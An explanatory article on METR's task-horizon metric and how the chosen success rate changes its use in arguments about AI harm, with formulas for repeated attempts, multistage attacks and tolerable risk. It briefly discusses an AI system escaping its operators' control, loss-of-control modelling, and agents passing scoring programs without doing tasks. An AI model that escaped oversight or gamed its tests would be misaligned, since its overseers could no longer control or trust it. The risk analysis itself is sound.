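# Choosing the Success-Rate Level for Task-Horizon Metrics Used as Risk Indicators

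## Task horizons and the success rate attached to them

A task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent here means a language model plus the software that lets it run commands and act on the results. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and calls it the "time horizon". If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

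Task horizons address a practical problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems researchers usually use to compare AI systems. A benchmark tends to cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models score near zero at first and near the maximum within a few years, after which researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish good models from better ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains that his team wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of progress. The time a task takes a human provides one, because it puts three-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

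Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the task horizon partly out of concern about risk. They open their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with dangerous things a capable enough system might do, such as developing weapons or copying itself beyond human control. They add that many leading AI developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards they need. Rein gives a related reason for the choice of tasks: the routes to catastrophe that most concern METR depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. People therefore use the same measure both to chart progress and to argue about harm, and the success rate that suits the first purpose may not suit the second.

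### How METR builds a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), the version used for the figures below, enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions, takes eight hours.

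Where possible, METR gets those durations by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. These professionals know their field but are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. An eight-hour task in METR's set therefore means eight hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and perhaps much less for someone who has worked on the code for years.

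*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relies on an expert's estimate of the human completion time for 29 percent of its tasks, because it has no usable timing for them. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The calculation also leaves out failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes those failures into account and finds horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. Human completion time is a sensible unit, but the measurements are approximate.

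Each agent then makes several independent attempts at each task, about eight in the 2025 paper and six according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An attempt either passes or fails, regardless of how long the agent took. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For a group of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores.

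In the last step, METR reduces thousands of passes and failures to one number by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of length takes up the same distance, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent. Because success falls with length, the 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two.

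### The formula, worked for Claude Opus 4.6

Two numbers fix the curve for each agent. One is h, the 50% horizon. The other is β (beta), the slope, which governs how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of human time t, the predicted chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h the fraction t/h is 1, and p comes out at one half whatever the slope. Rearranging the equation gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and solving that for t gives the horizon at any success level p:

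horizon at level p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller slope flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good worked example because METR has published several alternative fits for it. In a note on the statistics, METR reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for the model. That figure reflects a March 2026 fix to a mistake in METR's fitting procedure that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The fix cut some of those horizons by 20 percent. In the same note, METR reports an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after adjusting for noise in the human times. This is 9 percent above the unadjusted value,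 which must therefore be about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Those two horizons determine the slope. One hour 10 minutes is a little under a tenth of 12 hours, and (1/4)^(1/β) equals that fraction when β is about 0.6. With h and β in hand, the first equation gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success rate, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
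| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The agent's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task from 12 hours to 24 lowers it by only ten percentage points, and raising it from 50 to 80 percent requires tasks one-tenth as long. The choice of success level therefore matters, because a modest change in it changes the horizon greatly.

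The curve looks more exact than the data behind it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally and points out that of the 19 software tasks in the set that should take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts do not depend on the curve, and the gap between them shows how much a result can depend on the success level chosen.

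Opus 4.6 is no longer the frontier model. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's later model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR had published its next round of measurements by then, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The same arithmetic applies to any agent once someone has estimated its h and β.

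### Why METR reports 50 and 80 percent

The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate because METR's model fits it directly, along with a slope, while every other horizon depends on both numbers. An error in the slope distorts a horizon more the further its success rate is from 50%, in either direction. For example, if the true slope for Opus 4.6 were 0.5 instead of 0.6 and the 50% horizon were unchanged, the 80% horizon would drop from about 70 minutes to 45.

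Horizons at very high success rates are also hard to measure because of faulty tasks, whichever curve is used. A 99% horizon describes tasks on which the agent almost never fails, so measuring it means counting rare failures, and a few faulty tasks can outnumber the real ones. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, estimated in a later METR note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken or unfair. METR has 228 tasks for the entire range, from seconds to more than 20 hours. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

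Kwa and colleagues added the 80% horizon to check whether their main finding, a steady exponential rise in the 50% horizon, depended on the choice of 50%. The growth rate at 80% was almost identical. Kwa has since called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The paper never established 80% as the level at which an agent becomes dependable, and some work requires a much higher success rate. Kwa gives the example of tasks that are not worth automating below 98%.

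The 80% horizons followed a trend matching that of the 50% horizons but were 4 to 6 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues concluded that models that could sometimes complete hard tasks could not reliably complete moderately long ones. For Opus 4.6 the factor is about ten, but part of that gap comes from the curve fitting, so it doesn't by itself show that newer agents have become more erratic. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening along its whole length, which widens the gap between the two horizons. When METR's analysts counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, and the factor shrank to about four.

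The same episode shows that the two published horizons are less independent than they look on a chart. METR derives both from a single curve with two parameters, rather than fitting the top and bottom separately. Kwa points out that an agent that gets better at the long tasks it seldom completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve. Anyone who cites the 80% horizon as independent support for a claim about the 50% horizon is therefore counting much of the same evidence twice. Fitting a different shape of curve changes both figures, and the small number of long tasks limits how low a success rate the curve can reliably estimate.

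### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for that long. When an agent succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, since it often writes in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent could also run unattended for days and achieve nothing, which would not lengthen its horizon. This matters for risk because a defender may have much less than 12 hours to notice an agent carrying out a 12-hour intrusion.

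METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check, so the horizon doesn't cover work in general. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer visually, through its screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. Someone arguing that an agent could help to make a pathogen, or talk an employee out of a password, cannot assume that the software horizon applies. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) also notes that METR's chart measures neither how many jobs AI can displace nor how likely an AI takeover is. The horizon can be only one step in an argument about harm.

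A 50 percent success rate also doesn't show whether the agent succeeds on about half its attempts at each task, or always on half the tasks and never on the rest. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. The distinction may not matter much when each task gets only one attempt, but it matters a great deal to someone who can keep trying.

Repetition does not lengthen a task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, an agent that spends an hour on each of a thousand companies' networks, looking for one it can break into, is doing one-hour tasks, and a larger campaign gives it more chances to succeed.

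A business that gives work to an agent usually needs most of it done correctly, so an 80 percent success rate may be too low. An attacker who can tolerate 999 failures may care very little about which tasks the agent can complete half the time. If a harm requires only occasional success, at what success rate should we measure the horizon?

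## Working out what success rate a harm needs

The right success rate depends on the harm, so choosing one starts with a harm argument, an explanation of how an agent's capabilities could lead to a harmful outcome. "AI will help criminals" is too vague to produce a number. A usable harm argument includes who or what makes the attempts, how many they can make in the period of interest, the consequences they face if an attempt fails, and which steps have to succeed. One can then calculate the required success rate, which is the chance of success per attempt at which the harm reaches a stated overall probability.

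Activities differ enormously in the reliability they need. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot's control inputs, where perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. Harms may vary just as much. In the formulas below, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and q is the overall probability of harm that would worry the person making the argument.

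### One attempt, or many cheap ones

If only one attempt is possible, p equals q. An AI system has roughly one attempt at escaping its operators' control if they would shut it down permanently after a failure. The 50% horizon then fits the harm argument only if the concern is a 50% chance of escape. Someone who would already be alarmed by a 5% chance should use the 5% horizon, which is much longer.

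Now suppose that an attacker can make n attempts, that each is independent of the others, and that failures cost almost nothing. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Harm reaches the overall probability q when that equals 1 − q, which gives

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

For a 50 percent chance of at least one success, each attempt needs a success rate of 6.7 percent if there are ten attempts, or 0.69 percent if there are a hundred. If a 5 percent chance of at least one success is enough to worry about, the required rates drop to 0.51 and 0.05 percent. When the worrying probability is small, dividing it by the number of attempts gives approximately the required rate. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If attempts tend to fail for the same reason, the required average rate is higher.

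The 50% horizon is a very late warning for a harm of this kind, because an agent that succeeds on half its attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

If the claim is about whether the harm happens to anyone this year, n has to include every attempt that anyone makes this year, not just one attacker's attempts. Fifty groups making 20 attempts each would make 1,000 attempts, and a success rate of only 0.005 percent per attempt would then give a 5 percent chance of at least one success. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to unsafe answers from language models, where the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore produce numbers of failures that differ by orders of magnitude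 once many people use them. The expected number of successes is different from the probability of at least one, however. If attackers can expect one success from a large number of independent attempts, the chance that they get at least one is about 63 percent.

### When a failure can end the series

Failures usually cost something. A defender may notice a failed intrusion and close the gap, or the attacker may run out of money. Suppose that each failure ends the series with probability d, and that otherwise the attacker simply tries again, with no limit on the number of tries. A failure that doesn't end the series leaves the attacker exactly where they started, so only two results matter: a success, with probability p, and a failure that ends everything, with probability (1 − p) × d. The overall odds of success are the ratio of the two. Rearranged, that gives

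p / (1 − p) = d × q / (1 − q)

The odds of p equal d times the odds of q, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If q is 50 percent, the required success rate p is 50 percent when every failure is final (d = 1), 33 percent when half of them are (d = 0.5), and 9 percent when one in ten is (d = 0.1).

That last figure is a little higher than the 6.7 percent for ten guaranteed attempts, although an attacker who keeps failing also gets ten attempts on average when d is 0.1. It is higher because the number of attempts varies. Some attackers are stopped after their first failure, and the few who get a very long series of attempts don't fully make up for them.

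The required success rate therefore depends partly on the defenders. If they improve their monitoring so that each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of ending the attacker's series of attempts, up from 10 percent, the agent needs a success rate of 33 percent instead of 9 to give that attacker even odds of succeeding. The length of task that should cause concern changes even if the agent stays the same.

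Catching one attacker doesn't stop the others, so the calculation for many attackers uses both formulas. With 100 independent attackers, there is an even chance that at least one succeeds if each has a 0.69 percent chance. If one failure in ten ends an attacker's series, each attacker reaches that chance with a success rate of 0.07 percent per attempt.

### When several stages must all succeed

Some harms consist of stages that must all succeed, which raises the success rate needed at each stage. An agent with an 80 percent chance at each of ten stages completes all ten only 11 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance completes them about 0.1 percent of the time. An agent needs a 93 percent chance at each stage to have an even chance of completing all ten. Researchers disagree about how many harmful plans have this structure.

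Retrying can undo much of the effect, depending on how many stages allow it. If an agent can try a stage m times without losing its earlier progress, its chance at that stage rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^m. Five tries turn 50 percent into 97 percent. Allowing five tries at only one of the ten stages raises the chance of completing the plan from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, while allowing them at all ten raises it to 73 percent.

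Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much depends on what a failure erases. They consider k stages, which they call milestones, and a total of B attempts, where each attempt is at a single milestone. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and (B × p)^k / k! if it keeps its progress. (The term k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, or 24 for four milestones.)

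Suppose a harm requires four stages, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt at a stage and 100 attempts in all. An agent that starts again after every failure needs four successes in a row and finishes less than 1 percent of the time, while one that keeps its progress needs any four successes and finishes about 99 percent of the time. To have a 50 percent chance of finishing, the agent needs a success rate per stage of about 32 percent if it starts again after each failure, but under 4 percent if it keeps its progress. An analyst who counts the stages without establishing whether progress survives a failure could therefore misjudge the required success rate by a factor of eight.

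The same problem affects conclusions from safety tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts someone could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. If failures erase all progress, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but it drops to ten if progress survives. These figures assume that success rates in the tests, where each run started from a prepared position, are at least as high as in real use.

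Multiplying the success rates of stages can also mislead when a horizon already covers the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and ten stages of that length add up to nearly 12 hours. Multiplying ten 80% chances gives 11%, but the model's predicted success rate on a 12-hour task is 50%. One possible reason for the gap is that an agent can notice an early mistake and repair it later. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar finding by Højmark and colleagues from 2024, that estimates built from milestones can understate how often an agent completes a task from start to finish. If the tasks used to measure a horizon resemble the entire harmful plan, it is better to treat the plan as one long task than to multiply its stages.

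The table compares the required success rates for two values of q.

| Structure of the harm | Required rate per attempt, q = 50% | Required rate per attempt, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 5% |
| 10 independent attempts | 6.7% | 0.51% |
| 100 independent attempts | 0.69% | 0.05% |
| Half of failures end the series | 33% | 2.6% |
| One failure in ten ends the series | 9% | 0.52% |
| Ten stages, one try at each | 93% | 74% |
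| Ten stages, up to five tries at each, progress kept | 42% | 24% |

### How much risk is tolerable

Choosing q means judging how much risk people should accept, and no formula supplies the answer. Other industries make this judgement openly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. If each flight hour counts as an attempt and each such failure as a success, the rule requires a success rate below one in a billion.

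AI developers have mostly not done the equivalent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds that developers had published for cyberattacks, meaning the capability levels at which they promise extra safeguards. Most lacked explicit probabilities and treated a model as simply above or below the threshold. Meta's framework referred to a model that can "reliably" complete complex security challenges, which suggests a high success rate. Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote of a "substantial chance" that a talented student with $1 million of computing could break critical infrastructure, which could mean 20 percent or 60. Jackson and colleagues also note that no criteria are widely agreed for when a risk becomes intolerable.

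Severity makes the choice of q more important. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of $1 million a year from one route to harm. If a success would cause $20 million of damage, the tolerable probability is 5 percent a year. If it would cause $2 billion, the tolerable probability is 0.05 percent a year. With 100 independent attempts a year, an agent would reach these limits at a success rate per attempt of about 0.05 percent for the first harm and 0.0005 percent for the second. The same agent could therefore be acceptable for the first harm but far over the limit for the second.

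Expected loss may be too lenient a rule for the worst outcomes, since a society can recover from many small losses but perhaps not from a single enormous one. Some people reject the calculation altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradition, drawn partly from the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, that treats certain risks as categorically intolerable. Taken literally, this view sets q to zero, so the required success rate is also zero. The fitted curve never reaches zero, however long the task, so no task horizon exists at that level. Someone who holds this view must either choose a very small q in practice or rely on evidence other than a horizon.

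### What risk models do with benchmark scores

A few researchers have tried to connect benchmark results to the probability of real harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe an early pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, a measure that resembles human time. The researchers told cybersecurity experts the hardest puzzle that a hypothetical model could solve and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware, one step of a longer attack.

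Without a model, the group's chance was 25 percent. The experts put it at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the analysis excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. Some experts thought that a model that could solve the hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while others thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware development because it is so messy.

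The question also left unclear whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, or in one try or several, and the experts made different assumptions. This matters for the choice of success level because an agent that solves a puzzle once in 20 tries can solve it if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed consistently.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues closed that gap in their later methodology, which counts a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. They chose this level to give experts a clear question and didn't derive it from a harm. A model that solves a harder task 20 percent of the time therefore counts as unable to solve it, even though that capability matters when failures have little consequence. The experts can partly correct for this, because the method encourages them to consider what else such a model could do.

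The accompanying report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, takes its scores from single attempts at each task. This is a looser standard than nine successes in ten, because an agent may pass once on a task it usually fails. The report's nine attack scenarios combine four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, as in the formula for stages. When an attacker can use any of several methods for a step, the chance that at least one works comes from the formula for repeated attempts, adjusted to allow for different success rates. A third rule applies when trying one method rules out the others, for example because it would expose the attacker.

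These models estimate harm from capability. None of them starts with a tolerable probability of harm and works back to the success rate at which to read a benchmark, although this could be done. Dividing the acceptable damage by the product of the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the maximum success rate per attempt.

The main difficulty would be estimating the number of attempts. The experts in the cyberattack study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. When failures have little consequence for the attacker, the required success rate is almost inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so a tenfold error in the number of attempts causes a roughly tenfold error in the required rate. The study's models suggested that the AI systems of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the study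 advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on what state-of-the-art AI risk modelling is, even though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for it.

### Someone or something has to try

The chance of harm depends on whether an attack is attempted, as well as on the agent's capability. An agent that could carry out an attack every time causes no harm if nobody uses it for that and it never attempts one itself. To account for this, q should be the worrying probability of harm divided by the chance that anyone tries. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anyone attempts a certain attack this year, and a 5 percent chance of harm would be too much. The chance of harm given an attempt must then stay below 50 percent. The 50% horizon is the right one if whoever tries can make only one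 attempt, but if they can make ten independent attempts, the required success rate is 6.7 percent.

If the chance that anyone tries is below 5 percent, no level of capability can make the harm 5 percent likely. This is only weakly reassuring, because willingness to try can change much faster than a safety policy. More attackers would also probably try as their chances improved, a link that Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out but leave out of their models. An estimate based on past attacks could therefore be too low by the time agents are capable enough to matter.

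The chance of an attempt is hardest to estimate when the AI system itself would make it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that quantitative modelling of this case breaks down at every stage. Researchers have no established way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to supply a base rate, and no mature tests of whether a model is inclined to try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that expert judgement may have to fill such gaps for rare and severe risks, but notes that the limits of expert judgement for advanced AI remain underexplored.

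A newer attempt, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), multiplies scores for several behavioural factors into one score. In simulated scenarios, this score correlated at 0.57 with the risk that emerged. It is useful for comparing models, but it measures how close a model is to conditions in which loss of control could emerge. It isn't a probability, so it can't be used as the chance of an attempt. Until someone can estimate that chance, a cautious evaluator can set it to 100 percent and calculate what success rate would then be dangerous.

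## What the percentage counts when attempts are repeated

An agent with a 50 percent success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but attempts at the same task are rarely independent. Retrying helps a great deal if the agent has an even chance at every task, but not at all if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. METR's curve shows only the average, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies from task to task.

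Repeated attempts reveal differences that a single-attempt success rate does not show. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the two measures that researchers use. At-least-one success (pass@k) is the chance that one or more of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and all-attempts success (pass^k) is the chance that all k succeed. The table gives both measures for ten attempts, under three patterns that all produce a 50 percent success rate on a single attempt.

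| Tasks of one length | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has an even chance | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Half always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at even chances | 50% | 67% | 33% |

### GPT-5 near its horizon

The bottom row is close to what METR found for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

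METR doesn't give success rates for the tasks in the mixed third, but 50 percent is a natural assumption because it makes the overall average 50 percent too. With ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 would then solve about 67 percent of tasks at least once. These are the third it always solves and nearly all of the mixed third, since ten attempts at even odds almost always include a success. Even a thousand attempts would leave the total at about 67 percent, because GPT-5 never solves the remaining third.

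That calculation assumes GPT-5 would never solve the tasks it failed on every attempt, which is risky with only about six attempts per task. If it had a 5 percent chance of solving each of those tasks per attempt, it would still fail all six attempts on about three-quarters of them. Ten attempts would then solve 40 percent of the unsolved third, raising the share of tasks solved at least once to 80 percent, and a hundred attempts would raise it above 99 percent. So 67 percent is a floor for ten attempts, and it is of very little use for estimating the success rate of an attacker who can make hundreds.

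### How often attempts agree

GPT-5 is not unusual. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of a model's attempts at a task gave the same result, across 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. Some agreement is inevitable, because agents pass nearly all of the shortest tasks and fail most of the longest. But all attempts gave the same result in 83 percent of model-task pairs, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent and each model's success rate on a task depended only on the task's length.

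METR's fit treats all the attempts as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption certainly wrong, but they point out that the fitted curve may still be accurate for single attempts. The assumption can cause errors when someone raises a success rate from the curve to a power to predict the results of repeated attempts.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, suggest checking for this mistake by comparing the rate at which all k attempts succeed with the single-attempt rate raised to the k-th power. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, two attempts both succeed 42 percent of the time, while squaring the single-attempt rate of 50 percent gives 25 percent. They advise investigating a large gap before treating repeated runs as independent. Differences in task difficulty could cause the gap, but so could a shared prompt or leftover data from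 an earlier run.

Newer agents show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks in repairing insecure software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, had mixed results on 44 and failed every attempt on the remaining 68. It therefore passed at least once on 73 percent of tasks. Those counts imply a single-attempt success rate of at least 60 percent. If attempts were independent, an agent with that rate would be expected to pass at least once on at least 97 percent of tasks.

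Retries also help some agents more than others, even when their single-attempt scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 scored within three percentage points of GPT-6 Astra on single attempts, but it solved 79 percent of tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 72.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On 66 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 6.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on single attempts but slightly above it over four, at 73.6 percent. Ranking agents by single attempts can therefore put the wrong one first when a harm needs only one success.

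*Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, reports an even sharper contrast, though on only 25 tasks. In one of its settings, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts but none all eight times. An Opus model solved only 17 at least once, but six every time. A bank would probably prefer the Opus model for its consistency, though a thief who could keep retrying might well prefer the Gemini model.

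### What a second attempt reveals

Agreement between attempts also provides information that no single-attempt curve can. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) plots a second curve beside METR's to show the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. If the agent solves each task either every time or never, the two curves coincide. If all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent, the two-attempt curve is the square of METR's, so it is at 25 percent where METR's is at 50. The actual two-attempt curve falls between these extremes.

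To estimate it, Zhao counts pairs of attempts. An agent that passes six of its eight attempts at a task has 28 pairs, and both attempts passed in 15 of them. The next step needs a model of how tasks differ. Zhao gives each task a chance of success of

e^(−Z × (t/s)^a)

where t is the task's human time, Z is how hard the task is for its length, s sets the time scale, and a governs how fast the exponent grows as tasks get longer. The chance of two successes is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/a) times longer also doubles the exponent. Two successes at length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success at length 2^(1/a) × t, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. On a logarithmic time axis, the two-attempt curve is METR's curve moved sideways, and the size of the move gives 1/a.

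If 1/a is near zero, attempts almost always agree, and if it is 1, two successes are as hard to get as one success on a task twice as long. Zhao estimates 1/a at 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 0.29 to 0.93. Given the model's slope of about 0.6, this estimate implies that two attempts both succeed 44 percent of the time on tasks at the model's 50% horizon. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is then 56 percent (between 53 and 60 across Zhao's interval), compared with 75 percent if the attempts were independent.

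Extrapolating the same model gives 63 percent for ten attempts and 68 percent for a hundred. If ten attempts are all at one task and agree as much as Opus 4.6's do, an even chance of at least one success requires an average success rate of about 38 percent, compared with 6.7 percent if the attempts were independent. The task length at which ten attempts give an even chance then falls from nearly 80 times the 50% horizon to about 2.3 times.

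I would not lean on the exact numbers, since they stretch a model fitted to a handful of attempts per task.

When Zhao estimated the shift using three attempts instead of two, the result differed significantly for five of the 20 models in METR's newer data. The method also makes three assumptions that the data can't confirm: that attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, that difficulty varies equally at every task length, and that METR's logistic shape is right.

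Another objection is that attempts may agree because they ran together, perhaps on the same faulty server. An attacker could then benefit from retrying a day later. Zhao compared pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no extra agreement within batches. The test is weak, though. In simulations with a real excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13 percent of the time.

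Zhao asked whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, as several analysts had inferred from METR's curve. The curve isn't enough to tell, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. A falling risk would put 1/a at 1 or above, and Zhao found no model whose interval lay entirely above 1. For all five frontier models in METR's original data, the interval lay entirely below 1, even when Zhao used only pairs from different batches. The newer data are less clear. Nine of ten frontier models fall below 1 in the main analysis, but none do when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on.

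Zhao also reports a finding from Merlet Echavarría's preprint *The Reliability Gap* (2026) about agents that must succeed every time. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original data, and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to about five hours. If all tasks of one length were equally hard, a 50% chance of four successes in four would require an 84% chance on each attempt, and for an agent with a slope of 0.8 the horizon would be about eight times shorter. Requiring consistent success shortens the horizon less than independent attempts would imply, for the same reason that allowing retries lengthens it less.

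### One target or many

How much this should reassure a defender depends on whether the attacker must hit a particular target. A spy who wants one company's designs has to break into that company, while a criminal gang seeking ransom can attack any company that might pay.

Suppose companies' networks resemble the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, so the agent always gets into a third of them, never gets into another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. The spy who makes ten attempts on one network has a 67 percent chance of getting in, because retrying doesn't help if the network is one the agent never gets into. The gang that makes one attempt on each of ten networks has a 99.9 percent chance of getting into at least one, and gets into five on average. The formula for independent attempts works for the gang but not for the spy, because each of the gang's attempts is on a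 different network. The formula would overstate the gang's chances if the networks all relied on the same well-defended software.

The difference between the spy and the gang is greater at low success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds at a long intrusion 5 percent of the time because it can always break into one network in 20 and never into the others. The spy, who needs one particular network, has a 5 percent chance however often the agent tries. The gang, with one attempt on each of 100 networks, has a chance of over 99 percent. If the gang can also tell in advance which networks are weak, it needs only one attempt.

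An argument about harm should therefore count the number of targets separately from the number of attempts at each. An AI system trying to escape its developer's controls faces one target, and if its method can't work, a thousand attempts may be little more likely to succeed than ten. For fraud or ransomware, the number of possible victims matters more than the number of attempts on each.

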